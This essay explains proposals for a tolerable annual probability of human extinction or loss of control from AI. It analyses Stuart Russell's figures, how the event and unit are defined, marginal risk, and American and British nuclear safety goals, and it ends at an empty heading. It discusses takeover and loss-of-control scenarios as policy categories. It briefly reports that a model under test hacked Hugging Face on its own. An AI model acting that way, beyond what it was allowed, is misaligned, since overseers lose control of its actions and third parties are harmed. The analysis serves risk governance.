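# Setting a tolerable probability of human extinction from AI

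## What a tolerable probability is, and the figures proposed for AI

A tolerable probability is the highest probability of a stated event, per stated unit such as a year, at which an activity may go ahead. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used such limits for decades. Some AI researchers now want one for advanced AI, where the event would be human extinction or a loss of human control over AI systems. A developer would have to show that the probability is below the limit before releasing a system or, under some proposals, before building it.

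The best-known figure, one in 100 million per year, comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, quotes his statement of 2 December 2025. In it, he demands proof that companies can reduce "the annual risk of control loss to one in a hundred million", which he takes to be the standard for nuclear reactors. He says they instead admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers".

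Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* summarises a July 2026 podcast in which Russell spoke of a transition after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". Extinction, the death of all human beings, is the most extreme outcome that might follow.

Russell has stated his figure in several ways that are not quite consistent. On the same 2 December, he gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and this time his figure was for extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he said the risk should be comparable to, or better than, the background risk from asteroids, and that humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". Around the same time, he returned to the comparison with reactors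 in an interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argued that if one in ten million per year is acceptable for a meltdown, extinction has to be somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

The New World's *Germansplaining* reports that at a conference in Munich in January 2026, Russell gave one in a million as the accepted annual risk of a nuclear meltdown, ten times the figure he had given Whitworth. He also likened a one in 100 million risk of extinction to the risk from an asteroid. A month later in New Delhi, he again gave the meltdown figure as one in ten million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

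The comparisons with reactors and asteroids rest on different arguments. The reactor argument is that society already insists on a very low probability of a bad accident, so it should insist on a lower one for something far worse. The asteroid argument is that a new risk no larger than one humanity already lives with would leave humanity's prospects much the same. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other. Whether regulators or astronomers would recognise the numbers is a separate question.

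Russell's statements about how far AI falls short vary more widely. He told Whitworth that present systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". In Munich he gave a factor of ten million, and in New Delhi "10 to 50 million". Dividing one in ten by one in 100 million gives ten million, but the one in ten has no stated period and the limit covers a single year. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, it becomes about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. Those are the factors Whitworth printed, though the interview contains no explanation of them. Russell's case does not depend on which factor is used, since all of them are enormous, but a regulator would still have to choose one.

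The proposals consistently place the burden of proof on the developer. Speaking to NDTV in September 2026 (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*), Russell compared merely slowing AI development to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier across the track that a developer may pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties. Other industries work in roughly this way. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study of nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and developers must then demonstrate that their products are suitably safe. *Taking control* (2023) had already proposed applying the idea to AI by requiring companies building powerful systems to present affirmative evidence that extinction risk stays "below an acceptable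 threshold", but it gave no number for that threshold.

### Other proposals

In a related proposal in May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and three students recommended that companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who weighed the chance that the first nuclear test would set off a runaway reaction. "They have to calculate the percentage," Tegmark said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that a figure agreed among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. But he named no limit, so a company that calculated and published a figure of 5% would have done what he asked, and his proposal leaves open whether it could then go ahead.

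In October 2025, Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, said that even a 1% chance of events as bad as extinction or the destruction of democracies is "not acceptable" (Fortune, 2025). He did not say what probability would be acceptable, or over what period. In *Principles for the AGI race*, William Saunders was not sure what probability of doom would have been too high for the 1945 test, but offered one in 1,000 as a likely figure. That is 100,000 times Russell's figure of one in 100 million, which suggests how little has been settled.

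Official and corporate documents mostly avoid numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop, finds that current thresholds and "red lines" are largely qualitative or tied to capabilities. "Meaningful uplift" to a would-be maker of biological weapons is a real concern, but two inspectors could judge it differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy did not explicitly state one. It recommended that the company state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

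### What people in the industry have estimated

The "one in ten" in Russell's statements refers to figures that people who build AI have given in public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI went as high as 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

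These people were answering different questions. Hubinger specified an event and a period. Williams also specified a condition, without which the figure would presumably be lower. Amodei gave no period or precise event, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes less severe than extinction. In New Delhi, Russell described the creators of AI as announcing a 25% probability of killing "every single person on Earth". If he was referring to Amodei's figure, his claim was stronger than Amodei's.

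### The terms

In safety engineering, risk usually has two parts, the probability of a harm and its severity. A cyclist is more likely to get a puncture than to go under a lorry, but worries more about the lorry because the harm would be much worse. It is sometimes useful to multiply the number of deaths an event would cause by its probability, which gives the expected deaths. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses this to show that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, Russell's limit of one in 100 million corresponds to a little over 80 expected deaths a year. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, since extinction either kills everyone or does not happen.

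A limit is the highest probability that would be tolerated, while an estimate is a best guess at the actual probability. One in 100 million is a limit, and Hubinger's 10% is an estimate. People can agree on one and disagree about the other. A third kind of figure, a risk bound, is a level that the true probability is argued not to exceed. Similarly, an engineer who certifies a bridge for 40 tonnes argues that it would take more than 40 tonnes to collapse it, without having to estimate the exact weight. Russell's request for proof is a request for a bound, which is harder to supply than a best guess.

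A tolerable risk is one that people accept for the sake of a benefit but still try to reduce. Most people tolerate the risk of driving because they want to get somewhere, and they wear a seat belt because the risk is real. The risk from falling aircraft parts is negligible, so hardly anyone takes precautions against it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British nuclear practice treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". A risk between the two is tolerable, which means the operator may run the plant but has to keep working to reduce it.

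That duty is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". For example, a homeowner whose stairs meet the building code should still fit a handrail, because it is cheap and prevents falls, but does not have to move to a bungalow. The principle matters for AI because a limit alone gives a developer no reason to reduce the risk further once it has reached one in 100 million, or persuaded a regulator that it has. Under ALARP, the developer would still have to take any further precaution whose cost was reasonable.

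*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself. The paper's example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers required safety measures, such as the ability to talk a non-expert through making a biological weapon. Drink-driving law shows why a capability threshold can be useful. Legislators care about crashes, but the law limits blood alcohol because a police officer can measure it at the roadside and cannot measure a driver's probability of crashing. Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled. Russell's figure is a risk threshold, while AI companies' policies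 rest mostly on capability thresholds.

The last distinction, between a measured frequency and a subjective probability, causes the most trouble. A motor insurer with a million customers can measure a frequency by counting how many crash in a year. A woman who gives a 70% chance that her brother will emigrate is expressing how strongly she believes it. Her number is a subjective probability, and it may be a sensible one. Estimates of extinction from AI, often called p(doom), are all subjective probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they have no standard method or historical data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own range is 10 to 20%, said in remarks quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". In the same article, Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also calls any figure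 a wild guess, but he judges doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### Reading the powers of ten

Writers on risk abbreviate small probabilities as powers of ten. The exponent gives the number of zeros, so 10⁻² is one in 100 and 10⁻⁸ is one in 100 million. Some write only the exponent. In *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a table of limits from many industries, −9 means one in a billion. Each step down makes the event ten times less likely, so an event at 10⁻⁸ is a million times less likely than one at 10⁻². For comparison, the chance of a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row is roughly 10⁻², and the chance of 27 heads in a row is roughly 10⁻⁸.

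| Power of ten | Odds | Heads in a row (about) | A figure of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1 in 10 | 3 | Hubinger's estimate for extinction within a decade (he says "over") |
| 10⁻² | 1 in 100 | 7 | The chance of catastrophe that Bengio calls unacceptable |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 13 | "Unacceptable" above this in British nuclear practice, per plant-year |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1 million | 20 | "Broadly acceptable" below this in the same scheme |
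| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million | 23 | Russell's usual figure for a reactor meltdown, per year |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 27 | Russell's limit for AI, per year |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1 billion | 30 | The strict end of Russell's range for extinction, per year |

The rows can be compared only once they use the same units. The American aviation rule cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also uses 10⁻⁹, for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, but that limit applies per flight-hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could therefore have an annual risk of about three in a million, which is 300 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out more generally that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without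 its time span and assumptions.

### The steps in setting a limit

Binding a developer to such a limit means answering a series of questions. Russell has answered some of them and left others to governments.

1. Name the event. It could be loss of control, or extinction, or takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will whether or not people survive. Russell has attached one in 100 million to loss of control and to extinction alike. In February 2026 he told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", which would mean several limits.
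2. Fix the unit and the baseline. A limit per year differs from a limit per AI system, and either may cover the total risk or only the marginal risk, meaning what one activity adds to the risk that would exist without it.
3. Choose the figure and give a reason for it, whether from other industries, from natural hazards or from somewhere else.
4. Weigh the risk against the benefits, and settle who is entitled to accept it on behalf of everyone exposed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI governance has largely skipped this step, and that the question "How safe is safe enough?" has no answer until society accepts some trade-off between risk and benefit.
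5. Estimate the actual probability, from evidence that so far consists mostly of theory and judgement.
6. Decide what counts as meeting the limit: whose estimate, with how much confidence, and which checkable requirement takes its place if no estimate is good enough.

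## Defining the event and the unit of the limit

A limit such as one in 100 million must specify the event it applies to. Suppose that one loss of control in ten ends in extinction. A developer that keeps its annual probability of losing control below one in 100 million then keeps the annual probability of extinction by that route below one in a billion. If the limit applied only to extinction, the developer's probability of losing control could be ten times higher. Russell has applied his figure to both events, so a regulator who adopted it would have to ask which he meant.

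Estimates have the same problem, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios points out. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Samuel Marks, a research lead at Anthropic, on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase that could cover many other events. An estimate can be checked against a limit only if both refer to the same event. Company policies can be even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found one that came no closer to a risk tolerance than mentioning "severe disempowerment of the human species" and the misuse of AI to make weapons.

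### Hard cases

Besides extinction, takeover and loss of control, a limit could apply to permanent collapse, in which some people survive but civilisation never recovers. This is close to what Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls an existential risk, one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The four events come apart in cases like these:

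| Case | Extinction | Takeover | Loss of control | Permanent collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that nobody can stop kills all but a few thousand people, who never rebuild | No | Only if it keeps power over the survivors | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power for good and keep people comfortable | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| People hand over one decision after another for 40 years, until they could not take them back | No | Arguable, since they agreed to each step | Yes, at some point | Arguable |
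| Terrorists kill everyone with a virus that an AI system designed for them | Yes | No | No | No |

A limit on extinction alone would not apply if a few thousand people survived, so it would permit the death of more than 99.999% of humanity at any probability. Hardly anyone who wants such a limit would accept that. If the survivors died out 60 years later, the event would become extinction after all, and someone would have to decide which year's limit it had broken. A lower threshold avoids the problem. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause, for example, several million deaths. But that threshold also covers disasters far smaller than extinction, for which a limit of one in 100 million a year may be stricter than most people would ask.

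Someone who minds only death and suffering may see little harm in the comfortable takeover, while someone who values self-government may think it one of the worst things that could happen. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, rates scenarios by severity and persistence. A comfortable takeover would rank near the top for persistence. Its severity depends on whether losing self-government counts as a harm, and a regulator who chooses takeover as the event to limit has decided that it does.

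An annual limit only works for an event that happens in a particular year, and a slow loss of influence has no clear date. Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk from the sudden kind, and Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because of its "uncertain nature". One possible solution is to limit the probability of being in a certain state by a certain date, for example that by 2040 no government can still switch off the AI systems its economy depends on. This would give people the same outcome to assess, though they would disagree about whether it had happened.

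In the terrorist case, the AI system does exactly what its users ask, so extinction could happen without any loss of control. A limit on loss of control would not cover this case.

### What anyone could observe in time

Nobody could observe extinction and then act on it. A takeover is lasting by definition, so by the time people were sure of it they could no longer reverse it, and a capable system might well hide it until then. Survivors of a collapse could not tell whether it was permanent or just very long. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as extinction would be. Of all these events, people could notice only deviation and bounded loss of control in time to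 act.

These milder events are too common for a tiny limit, though. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control, and existing definitions differ on whether control can be regained. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control. In July 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. The hack was almost certainly not a loss of control under the Singapore wording, but it probably was under the bill's, which would already make a limit of one in 100 million a year look absurd.

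A tiny limit suits only events that nobody could observe in time, because the observable ones happen too often for it. It seems better to set a very low limit for extinction and takeover and a higher one for recoverable losses of control, where a regulator can count the breaches. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators in other fields do something similar, often setting one threshold for the death of an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once.

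When a risk is split into parts, the small allowances for each part add up to a larger one. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and her co-authors report that regulators replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000, which is close to the sum of the three. AI companies mostly judge each risk separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they often omit or leave implicit how these judgements should combine into one about the whole system.

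### Choosing the unit

Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Each unit suits a machine that does much the same thing from one hour or year to the next. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits the business cycle, but they note that someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years. A limit that covered only harm within the year would miss that attack. Counting all the harm that follows from a release toward the year of release would be safer, though it makes the estimate harder.

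A limit per model is convenient because a developer has to decide about each model anyway. But the total permitted risk then grows with the number of models, and a developer that split one large release into ten small updates would get ten allowances. In addition, Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring systems in use, that risk is not a fixed property of a model and may change with the data, hardware and conditions of use. The same model would need one estimate for answering homework questions and another for use with access to a bank's computers.

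A limit per training run would cover systems that are never released to the public, but it would require a risk estimate before anyone knows what the run will produce. Under a limit per developer, the total allowed risk would depend on the number of companies rather than the number of models. Two companies that merged would lose half their combined allowance, and a company that spun off a laboratory would gain a second allowance.

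The remaining option is a single limit on the total risk from the whole transition to superhuman AI. Whether this makes more sense than an annual limit depends on whether the danger recurs. An annual figure is useful for a recurring risk such as smoking, because a smoker can sensibly ask how much each further year adds to his risk. It is no use to a patient with a 10% chance of dying in surgery, who runs the risk only once, to learn that this averages 0.25% a year over the 40 years she hopes to live.

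AI may involve both kinds of risk. People could misuse powerful models every year for as long as the models exist, which is a recurring risk. The risk of building the first system much more capable than its makers looks more like that of the operation. Hubinger, who put the probability of extinction within a decade at over 10%, said that current models pose "low" risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves, according to IBTimes Australia. If he is right, most of the decade's risk falls in the years when superintelligence emerges.

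### Converting between units

If the probability of an event is *p* in each year, given that it has not happened yet, the probability that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small probabilities this is close to *n* times *p*. A 10% probability over ten years corresponds to an annual probability of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

That conversion assumes the risk is spread evenly over the decade, and Hubinger's remarks are evidence against that. If nearly all of a 10% risk fell in the last two years of the decade, it would be about 5% in each of them and close to zero in the other eight. A developer could then meet an annual limit for eight years and exceed it by a factor of five million in the ninth. An annual limit therefore has to be met in every year, because averaging over a long enough period can make any one-off risk look small.

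If the limit is instead one in 10,000 per model, a figure that has come up in online debate, and developers release 30 models a year, the total risk is about 0.3% a year, or about 3% over ten years. A limit that sounds strict for one model therefore allows a yearly risk 300,000 times Russell's limit.

Even the same number gives very different limits in different units, as this table shows for a ten-year period with ten developers and 30 models a year:

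| Limit as stated | World total per year | World total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million for the whole ten-year transition | 1 in 1 billion on average | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 million per year, worldwide | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million per developer per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million per model | about 1 in 3.3 million | about 1 in 330,000 |

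The most lenient reading allows 300 times as much risk over the decade as the strictest.

The sum of the models' risks is an upper bound on the total risk if each harm comes from a single model. The true total may be lower, because developers use similar technology and their models may be safe or unsafe together. If all 30 models shared one possible flaw that had a one in 10,000 chance of being deadly, the yearly risk would be one in 10,000, not 0.3%. But the sum can leave out harms that several systems cause together, such as those Chin describes from interacting AI agents, which nobody can trace to a single agent. Developers who each assess only their own model will not count these harms.

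### Sharing out a world limit

A world limit of one in 100 million a year, shared equally among 30 models, leaves about one in three billion for each. It is much less clear who should get a share. Equal shares for ten developers would be one in a billion each. If an eleventh developer arrives, either the others give up part of their shares or the newcomer gets nothing, which the existing developers might prefer. Shares could instead follow the number of users or the amount of computing power, but then the largest companies would be allowed to create most of the risk. Companies could also trade shares, as they trade carbon permits. But carbon trading relies on inspectors who can estimate emissions fairly well, and nobody can estimate a company's contribution to extinction risk as well as that.

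Dividing the limit among countries also raises a question of fairness. Koessler and colleagues think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies offer their services globally. Allocating shares by population would give India more than a sixth of the allowance, which it could sell or decline to use. Allocating them by the present size of each country's AI industry would give most of the allowance to the United States and China, while people everywhere else faced the same risk of dying. Any division fails if one country stays out. If that country's developers ran a 1% risk every year, the total would be a million times the limit even if every other country stopped AI development.

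Any scheme also has to say which activities use up a share. For misuse by the public, it makes sense to count from release, when outsiders get access. For loss of control, release is probably too late. According to CBS News, the Hugging Face hack happened during a test, and one of the two models in the test had not reached the public. The self-improvement that worries Hubinger would also happen largely inside a company, possibly months before a release. A limit that covered only released products would leave out much of the risk that led people to propose one, so training and internal use should count, even though they are harder for outsiders to inspect.

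### Marginal and absolute risk

So far the limits have been on absolute risk, the whole probability of the event. Developers increasingly assess marginal risk instead, which is the risk their model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines in use, including human performance, the AI models available in 2023, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They think the general approach is sensible, partly because marginal risk is easier to measure. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from a library, a chatbot should be judged by how much it adds to the danger.

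Koessler and colleagues prefer to use marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as an AI system that escapes control. The new danger did not exist before AI, so the marginal risk compared with a world without AI is the whole risk. It looks small only if the baseline includes other people's AI.

A reader's comment on the essay *marginal risk is bs* shows how small one developer's marginal risk can look. The commenter imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first system built determines the outcome. The chance of extinction is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two. These three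 contributions add up to less than nine points, which leaves more than 80 points of the risk not attributed to any developer.

Under the same assumptions, if there were 13 developers, each would add about three in a billion to the risk from the other 12. All 13 would meet a limit of one in 100 million on marginal risk, even though the chance of doom would be 90%. The commenter calls the model oversimplified, and it ignores the possibility that the developers might agree to stop. But it still shows that a limit on marginal risk need not limit total risk at all when the baseline includes rivals' risk.

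The total risk can also rise gradually. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model with the riskiest ones already available, every model may look like a small step while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The essay adds that a developer can shrink any marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month add 10% between them. Koessler and colleagues see a danger in counting systems rivals are expected to build in the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

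A similar problem arises in law. If two people light separate fires and either fire alone would have burnt down the house, each can say that the house would have burnt without him. Developers could make the same argument under the test that Koessler and colleagues suggest as a minimum for causation, which asks whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. It is more sensible to ask what each person's fire did, and a limit on AI could similarly assign each developer the probability that its own system causes the catastrophe. In the example with three developers, that is about 30% each, which adds up to the total of 89%. With 13 developers, it is about 7% each, and all of them exceed the limit.

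This rule would be hard on a developer that made the world safer. Another commenter on the essay objects that people who work on advanced AI justify their work by saying it improves the odds, not that it adds little risk. They presumably think a more careless company might otherwise build the technology first. If they are right, their marginal risk is negative, yet they could still exceed a limit on the risk from their own systems. A regulator could make an exception for such a developer, but every developer would probably claim to qualify.

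## Deriving a figure from nuclear and industrial safety limits

Russell's comparison with reactors assumes that regulators hold nuclear power to a very small probability of disaster. The American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), at first had no such figure. In 1954 Congress called for "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. For 20 years officials assumed that certain bad accidents would happen and required designs that could cope with them. Nobody had a method for calculating how likely those accidents were until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

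The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history from 2025, describes where the later figures came from. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its safety objectives better. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed trial limits in 1980, industry groups offered rival ones, and the NRC adopted its final policy in August 1986.

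### The goals of 1986

The policy sets two qualitative goals. The first is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Coal was an undemanding standard, since the advisory committee had estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large power station.

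Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first objective limits the annual risk to one in two million. Later guidance for new reactor designs uses that figure, along with one in 500,000 for cancer. According to *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, both figures rest on American death rates from the 1980s that nobody has updated.

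The Commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would have no special concern about a ratio that low. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The number therefore came from a judgement about what should reassure nearby residents, and a different Commission might have picked 1% or 0.01%.

A 1983 draft of the 1986 policy set a limit on damage to the reactor itself: a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year of operation. The Commission dropped this from the final version, but in 1990 it called the same figure a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its rules on accident prevention. Industry groups had arrived at one in 10,000 by considering the whole fleet of reactors. One group wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades. The reactor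 company General Atomic associated the figure with an even chance of one such event over the life of the American nuclear programme.

The figure for radioactive releases took longer to settle. The 1986 policy suggested that a large release should be less likely than one in a million per reactor-year, but did not define "large". NRC staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. In 1997 the staff proposed one in 100,000 for a large *early* release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can effectively evacuate. They used existing risk assessments to work out what frequency would meet the objective for prompt deaths. The proposed frequency meets that objective if an early release has about a one in 20 chance of killing an average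 person within a mile.

### How a risk assessment produces the numbers

A probabilistic risk assessment lists things that could go wrong and traces each one to its possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its connection to the grid once in 20 years. Each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50, and when both fail, engineers restore power too late one time in ten. If the generators fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500. The frequency of core damage by this route is then 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10, or one in 500,000 per year.

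Analysts repeat the exercise for other events, such as burst pipes, fires and earthquakes, and add up the results to get the core damage frequency. They then estimate how often the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, would also fail. Finally, they use the size of the release, the weather and the local population to estimate deaths. Each stage adds uncertainty, which is one reason regulators prefer to stop at core damage.

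The weak point is often the assumption that failures are independent. If a flood or a shared maintenance error disables both generators in one power cut out of 500, the sequence above becomes six times as likely. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators.

In 1987 the NRC's advisers acknowledged a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", which they attributed to variable data, poor understanding of some physical processes and the certainty that any analysis would leave something out. They still thought regulators would make more consistent decisions with the calculations than without them.

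### Whether the goals bind anyone

The Commission uses the safety goals to judge whether its detailed rules are good enough, not to decide whether a plant gets a licence. It presumes that a plant that complies with these rules is adequately safe. In 1986 it wrote that the goals were no substitute for its regulations and should not be the sole basis for licensing decisions. In 1990 it said that the uncertainties were still too large to use the numerical objectives as licensing requirements.

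Road safety works in a similar way. A town may aim for fewer than two road deaths a year and set its speed limits accordingly, but the police fine drivers for speeding, not for raising the expected number of deaths.

NRC staff describe the safety goal policy as "not a regulation" but say that it influenced how the agency analyses proposed upgrades to existing plants. To require an upgrade beyond what adequate protection demands, the NRC has to show that it would improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. A reduction in core damage frequency of at least one in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial.

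Calculated risk has recently gained a larger role. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the rule keeps a fixed limit on radiation dose for one class of accident, and for other accidents requires applicants to demonstrate safety using "comprehensive risk metrics". Applicants propose these metrics and their targets themselves, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), which quotes the NRC as saying that the targets "do not constitute a real-time requirement".

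The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC changed a proposal on health objectives before issuing the final rule. *Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power, criticizes the final rule for referring to the health objectives without making them law and for never defining "safe enough". Another NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use calculated risks to show that a change to a plant has little effect on safety.

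A rule that no company may build an AI system until it proves that the probability of human extinction is below one in 100 million would be stricter than American nuclear law, both in the number it sets and in the kind of requirement it imposes. The higher stakes could justify this, but the rule's supporters cannot say that they are only asking AI companies to do what reactor operators already do.

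### The British scheme

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published an account of tolerable nuclear risk on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor. Many experts had thought the subject too uncertain and too difficult for the public, but HSE argued that people should have an accurate account of the risks industry imposes on them.

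The scheme's upper threshold of one in 10,000 a year and lower threshold of one in a million a year both apply to an individual member of the public's risk of death. The ALARP duty applies between them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond nuclear power. It reports that consultation respondents accepted the framework as universally applicable, though they presumably had hazards such as railways and chemical works in mind rather than human extinction.

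The British upper line is 200 times the American objective for prompt deaths, but British regulation is stricter than that ratio suggests. An operator just below the line must still take further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, quotes legal advice that this judgement should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

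A chemical works where the worst accident would kill 500 people may therefore have to spend more on safety than one where it would kill five, even if each neighbour's risk is the same. But HSE's policy, set out in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks that matter only because so many people could die together. In the short term, HSE asks companies to take cheap precautions voluntarily.

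### What the accident record shows

Nuclear power has a long enough history for a rough test of the American core damage figure. Power reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is one accident per nearly 7,000 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years. Some smaller and earlier reactors also suffered core damage, so a broader count would give a higher rate.

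At one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is two. If accidents happen independently, the chance of three or more is about 32%, so the record is consistent with the figure. The Reactor Safety Study's prediction for American reactors, about one in 20,000, looks somewhat optimistic when applied worldwide, because the expected number of accidents would be one and the chance of three or more about 8%. Both figures look worse if we count damaged reactors instead of accidents, but the same tsunami damaged all three reactors at Fukushima, so they should not count as independent evidence.

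The world's reactors also differ greatly, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design with no Western-style containment. American reactors have had one such accident in very roughly 5,000 reactor-years, compared with an expected 0.5 at the benchmark rate. One accident is too few to show whether the true rate is at the benchmark, somewhat above it or well below it.

The record shows much more clearly that the world's reactors have not achieved Russell's usual figure for a meltdown, one in ten million per reactor-year, whatever regulators require. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 0.002, and the probability of three or more would be about one in 750 million.

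### Checking Russell's comparison

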